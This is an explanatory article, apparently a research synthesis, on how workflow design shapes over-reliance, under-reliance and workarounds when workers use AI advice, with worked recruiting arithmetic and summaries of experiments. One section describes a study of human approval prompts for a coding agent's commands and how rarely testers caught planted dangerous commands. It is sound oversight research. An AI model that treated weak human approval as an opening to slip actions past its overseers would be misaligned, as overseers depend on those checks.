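# How workflow design shapes over-reliance on AI and working around it in organisations

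## How AI advice enters a workflow, and how reliance is measured

Workflow design, in an organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI), is the set of choices that determine when a worker sees an AI output, what the worker can do about it, and which cases reach a person at all. The output may be a score, a warning, a drafted letter or a finished decision. Workers sometimes accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance), and some avoid the official procedure altogether. Researchers described all three behaviours in industrial plants decades before current AI systems existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work on automation.

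### One job under five arrangements

Suppose a recruiter has 100 applications for one post and an AI system that predicts whether each applicant is worth interviewing. Reading an application properly takes five minutes, so reading all 100 takes a little over eight hours. (The times here and below are invented; only their relative sizes matter.) The system can fit into the recruiter's work in at least five ways.

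When advice is available on request, the recruiter reads the application first and asks for the AI's prediction only when it seems useful. Checking the advice takes almost no extra time, because the recruiter has already read the application. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a version of this at the recruitment company Jobindex. Recruiters there search a database of over 180,000 CVs, and for each job they either look at a slate of AI recommendations first or skip it and search by hand. They often choose based on how difficult the job seems and which industry it is in. This makes such a workplace hard to study, because the jobs with AI advice already differ from the jobs without it.

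When the advice is shown with every case, the recruiter sees a score at the top of each application before reading it. The recruiter still makes every decision, but agreeing with the score takes a few seconds, while checking it takes five minutes. Formal models of effort and reputation try to explain how workers respond to this difference.

With an alert, the recruiter works alone until the system detects a possible problem, such as contradictory employment dates, and interrupts. The recruiter can dismiss the alert. Checking it takes perhaps two minutes, plus the time needed to resume the interrupted work, even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings or prompts as their number grows. Applications without an alert pose a less obvious problem, because assuming they are fine takes no time, while checking each one takes five minutes.

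When the AI drafts, it writes a letter of invitation or rejection, with reasons, and a person must accept or reject the letter before the work continues. This gives the recruiter formal control, but reading a letter takes half a minute, and comparing it with the application takes five and a half. A recruiter who only reads the letters finishes the pile in 50 minutes, while checking them all takes more than nine hours, which is longer than the job took before the AI was introduced.

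Under automatic routing, the system acts before any person does, and for most applicants its decision is final. If it rejects 60 applicants and passes 40 to the recruiter, the recruiter can overrule it only on those 40. Reading the other 60 applications would take five hours that nobody has scheduled, but reading a random sample of six would take half an hour. Escalation can mean that the AI passes a case to a person, or that a worker passes it to someone with more authority or expertise. The information used to filter applicants can make a large difference. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists selected using reports from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those selected using résumés. The pass rate among finalists does not show how many good applicants either filter rejected.

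### The terms and their history

An override is a worker's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance is failing to override a wrong recommendation, and it is measured as the share of wrong recommendations that the worker accepts. Under-reliance is overriding a correct recommendation, and it is measured as the share of correct recommendations that the worker rejects. Trust calibration is how closely a worker's trust in the AI in a given case matches the AI's reliability in that case.

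Routing around means getting work done outside the official human-AI process. A recruiter can do it by ignoring the tool, approving drafts unread so that the file looks right, skipping a required check, or pasting applications into a chatbot the employer has not authorised (often called shadow AI). Approving a wrong letter unread is both routing around and over-reliance, and it looks the same as a careful approval in a click log.

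Bainbridge (1983) described most of this in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, whose job is then often to monitor the system. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Operators also stop monitoring properly when the automatic system has worked acceptably for a long time, a habit now called automation complacency. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even a diligent operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", which is to judge whether the computer is deciding well when the company installed it because it decides better than the operator.

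The same paper describes early cases of the other behaviours. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Escalation also fails if the supervisor has had no more practice than the operator who calls for help. In an experiment that Bainbridge cites, computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. These are remarks and single cases from process control and aviation, without rates, but they suggest mechanisms that later researchers could test.

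In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two opposite errors their names in that field. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They added abuse, which is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left working with it. They say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because the designers ignored how rare the thing they wanted to detect is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants forge a diploma, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 990 honest applicants. The recruiter gets about 59 alerts, of which about 50 are false. Ignoring the detector is a fairly reasonable response, but it means missing the nine forged diplomas that the detector caught.

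*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplied the missing account of the attitude behind the behaviour. It defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See also separated calibration from two finer properties. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions of the system or to the whole system. A recruiter might have about the right trust in a screening tool on average, yet trust it equally when it assesses engineers, which it does well, and career changers, which it does badly.

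Two later papers seem to disagree about whether people prefer human or algorithmic judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies, three of which asked people to forecast how well real MBA applicants had gone on to do. The statistical model forecast much better than the participants (its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, theirs 0.16). Participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither the model's performance nor their own, and 2.49 among those who had watched the model.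 Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. This work gave rise to the term "algorithm aversion", which means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that would do at least as well.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, with people relying more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. They gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and measured weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate as a share of the distance to the advice. When guessing how heavy someone was from a photograph, people moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's supposed advice and 30% towards other people's. In another experiment, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

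The two papers' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. None of Logg's participants had seen the algorithm err, and in Dietvorst's studies the people who hadn't seen the model err also chose it or were indifferent. Logg's last main experiment may be more worrying for workplaces. In it, 70 national security professionals discounted advice from any source and ended up less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. Both papers predate chatbots at work, and their algorithms were simple statistical models or averages.

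### Counting the two errors

The recruiter in the earlier example sees an AI prediction with every case. Suppose the AI is right about 85 of 100 applicants, and the recruiter rejects 10 of the 85 right predictions and 6 of the 15 wrong ones. Under-reliance is the share of right predictions rejected, which is 10 out of 85, or 12%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong predictions accepted, which is 9 out of 15, or 60%. The recruiter accepts 75 right predictions and rejects 6 wrong ones, so 81 final decisions are correct, compared with 85 for the AI alone.

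A general rule follows from the bookkeeping in Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Where the only answers are yes and no, rejecting a wrong output always produces the correct one, so:

AI accuracy = right outputs accepted + right outputs rejected

joint accuracy = right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain from having a person review the outputs, which is the number of wrong outputs rejected minus the number of right outputs rejected. This recruiter rejected 6 wrong outputs and 10 right ones, so the gain is 6 − 10 = −4. Overrides help only if more than half of them reject wrong outputs, and only 6 of this recruiter's 16 did.

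The recruiter rejected 40% of wrong outputs and 12% of right ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. But right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 85 to 15, so the recruiter would have to reject wrong outputs at nearly six times the rate of right ones just to match the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 95 times in 100, the ratio would have to be 19, and the same two rejection rates would lead to nine fewer correct decisions per 100 than the AI alone, instead of four fewer. When there are more than two possible answers, the required ratio is higher still, because a worker can reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a good applicant is worse than holding a wasted interview, an employer might sensibly accept some loss of accuracy to miss fewer good applicants.

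Many organisations could read an acceptance rate straight from their logs. In the example it is 84%, and it is close to useless by itself. Compare three recruiters who each accept 84 of the same 100 outputs, the last of whom rejects 16% at random:

| Recruiter | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 10 | 6 | 12% | 60% | 81% |
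| A better judge | 4 | 12 | 5% | 20% | 93% |
| A random rejecter (on average) | 13.6 | 2.4 | 16% | 84% | 74% |

At this acceptance rate, joint accuracy could lie anywhere from 69% to 99%. The range can be wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two thirds of the time, people follow it two thirds of the time, and joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. The random rejecter would go from 74% to 85% by accepting everything, without getting any better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a design change can look successful simply because people accept more advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore advises reporting responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

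Even the two separate rates can point the wrong way. Going by them, the first recruiter's main fault is over-reliance, at 60%. Yet that recruiter would have scored higher by accepting every output, which takes over-reliance to 100%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed splitting the loss in two. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, the other from choosing the wrong occasions. In a simplified version of their method, a perfect judge who also had to reject 16 outputs would reject all 15 wrong ones and one right one, and score 99%. So 18 of the 19 points that the recruiter lost come from which outputs they rejected, and one from how many. (Guo and colleagues use a more realistic benchmark, the best that anyone could do with the information available.)

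Some of the nine wrong outputs that the recruiter accepted may match mistakes the recruiter would have made without the AI. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's answer and allow a change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts out right, sees wrong advice and switches, because reliance can't be measured when the person and the AI already agreed. If the recruiter would have made five of the nine mistakes alone, this stricter count gives an over-reliance rate of 4 in 10 instead of 9 in 15. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also looks only at initial disagreements, and reports the overall switch rate separately from the two errors because a switch can be towards or away from the correct answer.

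The answer-first procedure is harder to use outside the laboratory. A recruiter who must answer before seeing the AI's advice has to read every application, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment beforehand, and that a person's first answer may anchor their second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty used the answer-first procedure, and twenty used lay people or crowd workers, so the best-measured evidence comes from conditions unlike those in most offices.

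Reliance is harder to measure when the AI writes a draft than when it gives a score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. A recruiter who fixes one false sentence in an AI-drafted rejection letter but misses another has neither accepted nor rejected the draft, so an evaluator would have to measure reliance claim by claim.

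Calculating any of these rates also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in hiring that information is incomplete. An employer eventually learns how the people it hired turned out but, as Logg and colleagues note about choosing employees, never sees what the alternative choice would have led to. Under automatic routing, errors among the 60 applications nobody read go undetected unless someone reads a sample of them.

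## Theories of why workers defer, override or work around

The two error rates measure what workers do with AI outputs, but the same error can have quite different causes. A recruiter who accepts a wrong prediction may have decided that checking wasn't worth five minutes, or may have read the application and missed the problem. One who rejects a correct prediction may want to look like someone the AI can't replace. Another approves a stack of drafts unread because there is no other way to finish by the deadline. Researchers have developed theories around each of these causes: effort, attention, reputation and workarounds. A design change that helps with one cause can be useless or harmful with another.

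### Effort

According to the effort account, workers do not check the AI's output if checking takes too much time. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of this. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good or bad, and the AI shows a score *s* between 0 and 1. The AI's precision is *a*. Good candidates' scores have the density *a·s*^(*a*−1), and bad candidates' scores have the mirror image, *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). At *a* = 1 the two densities are identical, so the score does not help the recruiter tell good candidates from bad ones. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

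The recruiter can go along with the score for free, or pay an effort cost *C* and learn the truth for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so *C* = 0.1 means that a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability that a candidate is good once the recruiter has seen the score:

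posterior = *s*^(*a*−1) / (*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*s*)^(*a*−1))

Checking is worth 1 − *C*, or 0.9. Following the score is worth the probability that it leads to the right decision. So the recruiter checks only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, here between 10% and 90%.

The effect on accuracy depends on *t*, the lowest score at which the recruiter still checks. Setting the posterior to 0.1 gives (*t*/(1−*t*))^(*a*−1) = 1/9, so *t* is 0.1 for *a* = 2 and 0.25 for *a* = 3. By symmetry, the recruiter also stops checking above 1 − *t*. The recruiter therefore checks a share (1−*t*)^*a* − *t*^*a* of cases, which is 0.81 − 0.01 = 80% for *a* = 2 and 0.422 − 0.016 = 41% for *a* = 3. Mistakes happen only when a good candidate scores below *t* or a bad one scores above 1 − *t*, which has probability *t*^*a*. The AI alone, taking every score above one half as a yes, is right with probability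 1 − (1/2)^*a*.

| Precision *a* | AI alone | Threshold *t* | Cases checked | Joint accuracy | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.10 | 80% | 99.0% | 4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.25 | 41% | 98.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.37 | 10% | 99.3% | 21% |

Going from *a* = 2 to *a* = 3 makes the AI much better and the final decisions slightly worse. This is Dell’Acqua's central theorem: joint accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision, because a useless AI gets every case checked and a perfect one needs no checking. (Dell’Acqua went on to test the idea in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters.)

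The dip is small, though, at about one extra mistake in 180 applications, and with these settings joint accuracy never falls below 98.4%. The theorem also leaves out the effort saved. At five minutes a check, the recruiter with the better AI saves more than three hours on every 100 applications. If we subtract the effort of checking from the value of correct decisions, the total rises at every step, from 0.90 with the useless AI to 0.91, 0.94 and 0.98. An employer who cares about both accuracy and effort would want the most precise AI in the table. The over-reliance rate in the last column can mislead as a measure, because it keeps rising even as joint accuracy recovers. By *a* = 5 the recruiter accepts a fifth of the AI's wrong outputs, but the AI produces very few of them.

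The small dip also depends on the AI showing a graded score. If it showed only yes or no, every case would look equally certain, so the same recruiter would check every case while the AI's accuracy was below 90% and none once it passed 90%. Joint accuracy would drop from 100% to about 90% at that point.

Dell'Acqua's other theorem is that algorithm aversion improves decisions. A recruiter who underestimates the AI checks cases that a well-informed colleague would accept without checking. These extra checks can only help because, as Dell'Acqua points out, the model assumes that checking never goes wrong. If the recruiter's own reading were right 95% of the time, using it in place of a score that is right 97% of the time would make decisions worse. So I would not read this theorem as a case for distrusting AI, because it mostly restates the assumption about checking.

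Losses get larger when the worker has less at stake than the employer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a worker who earns a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and spends effort to work out an answer alone. The worker follows the AI whenever

(own accuracy − AI accuracy) × (reward + penalty) < effort

so even a worker who is more accurate than the AI will follow it if the difference is small enough.

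*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) allows for checks that miss errors and for an employer with more at stake than the worker. In its illustrative settings, a worker gets 75% of tasks right, and the gap between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. If the AI is right 60% of the time, a worker who is bad at spotting its errors, and for whom doing the task takes effort worth 1.5 points, does the task by hand, because handing it over would lose 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 points through extra failures. If the AI improves to 65%, that loss falls to 1.4 points, so the worker hands over everything unchecked and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, which makes all or nothing the best choice. Workers who are good at catching errors can gain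 from the AI, because they can delegate and still check.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that paying workers for accuracy becomes unaffordable as AI improves. In its simplest example, the effort of catching a share *e* of the AI's errors is equivalent to losing *e*²/2 in pay, so catching half of them is equivalent to losing 0.125 per task. If the employer pays a reward for each correct output, extra effort raises the worker's expected pay only when the AI has erred, so the worker chooses *e* = reward × AI error rate. To get half the errors caught, the employer must pay 5 per correct output when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. More elaborate accuracy bonuses can slow this increase but not stop it.

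Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If 5% of tasks contain a deliberate mistake, and catching one earns a bonus of 10, the worker again chooses *e* = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however good the AI is. The bonuses cost 0.25 per task on average. Workers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so the researchers suggest altering AI outputs in realistic ways or reusing old errors that people have already corrected. Their impossibility result also assumes that pay can't go below zero, so an employer who can fine or dismiss people for missed errors has other options.

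The effort account does not easily explain under-reliance. In all these models, overruling the AI takes work, so nobody would do it without expecting a better answer. Yet people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments turned down a forecasting model that many of them had seen do better, even though choosing it would have taken no effort.

### Reputation

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, argues that a sensible worker might overrule a better AI because agreeing with it looks bad. In the model, a worker makes a yes-or-no forecast after seeing an algorithm's forecast. Strong workers are more accurate than the algorithm and weak ones are less so. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees both forecasts and eventually the outcome, and the worker cares only about how likely the manager thinks they are to be strong.

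In equilibrium, strong workers always report their own view, and weak workers who disagree with the algorithm override it some of the time. The company would like strong workers to use their own judgment and weak workers to copy the algorithm, but this is not an equilibrium. Only strong workers would then override, so a single override would prove that a worker was strong, and every weak worker would want to override too.

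Suppose strong workers are right 90% of the time, weak workers 60% and the algorithm 75%, and that the manager starts out thinking a worker is equally likely to be either. Solving Weitzner's equations for these numbers, weak workers override in about two thirds of disagreements. After a disagreement between the worker's own view and the algorithm's, the manager's estimate of the chance that the worker is strong depends on what the worker reported:

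| Worker's forecast | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the algorithm | 69% | 27% |
| Agreed with the algorithm | 55% | 14% |

A weak worker who disagrees with the algorithm is right only one time in three. But overriding and following both leave the manager's estimate at 41% on average, so weak workers have no reason to stop overriding. Average accuracy is 77.5%, when it could have been 82.5%.

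A company can gain almost nothing from buying an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than its workers are on average. In Weitzner's example, strong workers are right 62% of the time, weak workers 55% and the algorithm 60%. Weak workers follow the algorithm in only 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. Joint accuracy is 58.5%, which is lower than the algorithm's alone and almost the same as the workers would achieve without it.

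The table also includes the assumption that being wrong alone damages a worker's reputation less than being wrong with the algorithm. I find this the hardest assumption to square with how at least some offices work. An employer who demands a written explanation for every failed override, but none for a failed acceptance, would reverse that order and push workers towards deference. Concern for reputation can therefore lead workers to override too often or defer too often, depending on which mistakes the manager blames them for.

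Weitzner lists further limits. The theory applies only when decisions are important and fairly infrequent, because otherwise the manager soon learns from workers' records who is good. A long-term wage that doesn't depend on performance would remove the motive to override the algorithm to look skilled, though it might attract weak workers. Hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager would also remove that motive, but the people who maintain the algorithm will usually want to see its output. If workers must instead commit to a forecast before they see the algorithm's, they report honestly, but weak workers can no longer benefit from its advice. Reputation can't fully explain algorithm aversion, since people also avoid algorithms when there is no manager to impress.

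### Attention

In both accounts so far, workers choose what to do with each output. The attention account is about people who intend to check but fail to, like the motivated observers in the vigilance studies Bainbridge described.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid without looking for evidence against it. Researchers had usually treated these as separate problems, but the review proposed one model of attention for both. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A reviewer with other duties will therefore look at the AI too little, but removing those duties creates another problem, because vigilance fades over a long, uneventful shift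 of watching the AI.

Rare errors are also harder to recognise when a person does look. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible needs much stronger evidence to reject an odd-looking AI-drafted letter when 1 letter in 100 is wrong than when 15 in 100 are. As wrong letters become rarer, the same reviewer will therefore let through a larger share of them, even with no loss of skill or effort.

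When real problems are rare, most of the alerts meant to show people where to look are false. If 1% of 10,000 cases have a real problem, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 cases. With 90% specificity, it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 sound cases. Of the 1,080 alerts, 90 are true, or about 8%. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the worker spends 24 minutes for every real problem found.

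Making the detector more sensitive barely changes this. At 99% sensitivity, 9% of alerts are true. Raising specificity to 99% instead cuts the false alerts to 99, so nearly half of all alerts are true. If five detectors each independently flag 10% of sound cases, 41% of sound cases will set off at least one. The 8,920 cases without an alert still contain 10 real problems, or one in every 892, and few people could stay vigilant for problems that rare.

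Dismissing most of these alerts might be a failure of attention, but it might also be a reasonable decision about effort, which is the main difficulty with the attention account. If catching a real problem is worth less than 24 minutes of work, ignoring the detector is correct. Someone who supervises an AI that is right 99% of the time should look less often than someone whose AI is right 80% of the time, and a researcher can't judge from a count of missed errors whether they looked too little without some standard for how often they should have looked. To separate the explanations, a researcher could increase the number of alerts while keeping the share of true ones constant and leaving enough time to check them all. A worker who is only weighing effort against benefit should respond to each alert as before, while alert fatigue would make a response to each one less likely.

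### Workarounds

The remaining account, *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), concerns workers who step outside the official procedure. It defines a workaround as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working, made to get past a perceived obstacle, which excludes lapses of attention and honest mistakes. A recruiter who approves a wrong letter unread to finish by five o'clock is therefore working around the approval step, but one who approves it because their mind wandered is not, even though the two look identical in a click log.

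In Alter's theory, a workaround begins when a worker has a goal and meets an obstacle. The worker thinks of ways past it, which depend on what they know how to do, and weighs the expected costs, benefits and risks of each. The monitoring system affects the chance of getting caught, the reward system affects the potential gain, and ethical considerations may rule some options out. The worker then picks one, or gives up and follows the rules. For the recruiter with 100 drafted letters, the official process takes more than nine hours. If the target is 100 letters in an eight-hour day, approving some of them unread can look like the only way to meet it.

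The obstacle that workers get around is often a safeguard. Alter describes nursing homes where the medication system blocked excessive doses, so staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug instead of discussing the order with the pharmacist or physician. Call-centre workers who had to complete every field before they could give an insurance quote typed in dummy data. In a child welfare service with seven days to complete each assessment, staff invented a new category, "Review Initial Assessment", which hid that complex cases were still unfinished. In each case, anyone reading the records would have thought that staff were following the procedure.

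The theory also covered unapproved tools long before chatbots. A hotel chain limited email attachments to a few megabytes and blocked social networks, so staff who had to stay in touch with customers secretly used the faster network reserved for guests. One manager paid for a private connection from home, with the tacit support of two superiors.

That support means the risk of punishment depends partly on local managers. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) examined when managers in two organisations allow workarounds in the hope of better performance. A rule against shadow AI may not deter workers if their team leader is pleased with the results.

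Workarounds can happen without laziness or bad faith. Alter stresses that they also happen when workers and managers want the same thing but the procedure doesn't fit the case. This conflicts with the effort account, in which better incentives would solve the problem. If a form can't record what happened, paying people more for accuracy may lead to more workarounds.

The theory is better at describing cases than at predicting them. Alter developed it by revising a diagram until it fit the published examples, and admits that he found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never attempted. Without such accounts, we can't tell which obstacles or sanctions stop people from attempting a workaround. The theory also doesn't weight its factors, so researchers can make it fit almost any outcome afterwards. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, add that researchers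 have used the word "workaround" for different phenomena, which casts doubt on some conclusions drawn from combining their studies.

### When the AI improves, prompts multiply or managers can see reliance

The four accounts make different predictions about three changes that are likely in many workplaces. The predictions about workarounds are less precise than the others because Alter's theory lists considerations but has no equations.

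| Account | The AI improves | Prompts multiply | Managers can see reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Less checking, and a larger share of wrong outputs accepted | Workers drop the checks that find least | More checking, if managers can see and reward it |
| Reputation | Weak workers override less | Little change, or fewer overrides for show | Weak workers override more |
| Attention | A larger share of the remaining errors missed | Responses to all prompts decline, including accurate ones | Little change |
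| Workarounds | Fewer, if the official path becomes easier | More skipped steps and token approvals | Fewer visible workarounds, more compliance on paper |

In the reputation account, a more accurate AI improves joint accuracy, but only up to a point. If the algorithm in the earlier example goes from 75% to 85% accurate, weak workers follow it in 54% of disagreements, up from 34%. Joint accuracy rises from 77.5% to 81.8%, but it goes from 2.5 points above what the algorithm achieves alone to 3.2 points below. Once the algorithm is more accurate than the strongest workers, the model no longer applies, because overriding the algorithm is no longer a sign of skill.

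The effect of better AI on workarounds depends on which tool improves. A better official tool removes some reasons to avoid it, although workers may come to see an approval step that almost never finds an error as a pointless obstacle. If the chatbot on a worker's phone improves faster than the employer's tool, shadow AI becomes more tempting.

More prompts could weaken the reputational motive if each one leads to a decision whose outcome the manager later sees, because the manager can judge skill better from a long record than from a show of independence. The other three accounts predict that people will respond to a smaller share of prompts as the number grows. Depending on the account, the remedy is to raise the share of prompts worth checking, reduce the number of prompts, or remove whatever slows the official path.

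The accounts differ most on what happens when managers can see how much workers rely on AI. The effort and reputation accounts both predict that workers will override it more often. However, workers who start checking properly will reject more wrong outputs, while those who want to look independent will also reject more correct ones. A manager who sees only acceptance rates can't distinguish between them and may reward someone who rejects outputs at random. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions, which carries a similar risk because a worker could earn it by overruling good advice.

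## Controlled experiments on simulated work

In a laboratory, researchers can change one feature of a job, keep the rest the same, and know in advance which AI outputs are wrong, which employers can rarely do. This lets them compare the accounts of effort, attention and reputation with what people do, at least over an hour or so.

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but two of the studies below used newer models and also found that people with AI advice didn't beat the AI by any useful margin. An employer can't tell from an average over so many tasks how to arrange work between people and AI, so experiments that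 compare different arrangements are more useful.

### Repeated approvals

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer, and many ask for permission before each command. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested this kind of approval step through a research vendor and described the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

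The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), so the over-reliance rate was 86%, even though the error was meant to be obvious. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

The automated check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the check missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone. If the testers' decisions had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The lower number suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise, which makes human approval a weak backup for this check.

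The effort account can explain the drop from 17% to 5% as well as alert fatigue can, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A selection effect may also contribute, since testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth. Anthropic does not report randomising when the dangerous prompt appeared, so some testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

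The size of the gap between people and the automated check should be treated with more caution than the testers' decline. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where destructive commands could not damage anything they owned, and some may have guessed this. People working on their own code would probably look harder, but it is unclear how much, since actual users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts (most of which are presumably safe). Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that made the automated check the default. The announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the check wrongly blocked, which matters because a check could stop all 1,053 dangerous commands by blocking everything, but it would then be useless. The testers' decline matches what vigilance researchers found decades ago.

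### Selective assistance

If people review cases badly when they review all of them, an employer could give them only some. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out which cases people should review in a fact-checking task, then tested their answer.

In the first stage, 1,501 people, recruited to resemble the adult population of the United States, each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Next to each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, based on output from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, working without internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

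People classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and they would have got 73.3% by copying the AI. The totals are close because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which was no help, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also worked least on these statements, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was at 50%.

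Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but they also didn't follow it enough. In the simplest effort models, a worker either checks properly or accepts the AI's answer. The participants seem instead to have checked briefly and then put too much weight on what they found. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. The AI puts the odds that a statement is true at 4 to 1 (80%), but a quick search points the other way, at 1 to 3 (25%). If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds, which gives 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, or a 57% chance that the statement is true. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule in which people raise each set of odds to some power before multiplying, where a power of 1 is correct. Their participants'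 powers were 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for their own:

4^0.8 × (1/3)^1.6 ≈ 0.52, or a 34% chance that the statement is true

This participant answers "false" and overrides the AI, although the search gave too little evidence to justify doing so. Searching for less time doesn't prevent the mistake if the person treats a quick search as strong evidence.

In an earlier study of professional radiologists, published in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues estimated powers of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own evidence. In the example above, those powers give 36%, so a radiologist would make the same mistake as a lay fact-checker, but by giving the AI too little weight rather than by being overconfident. For the fact-checkers, the researchers estimate that correcting overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting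 their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. Telling them how accurate the AI is would therefore do little good, and they would gain more from learning how often they are wrong themselves. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule.

The lost effort did little damage. When the AI's probability was below 25%, seeing it made people's own evidence 2.7 points less likely to support the correct answer. At higher probabilities, seeing it made almost no difference.

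In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also includes results for the AI working alone. Times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
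| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
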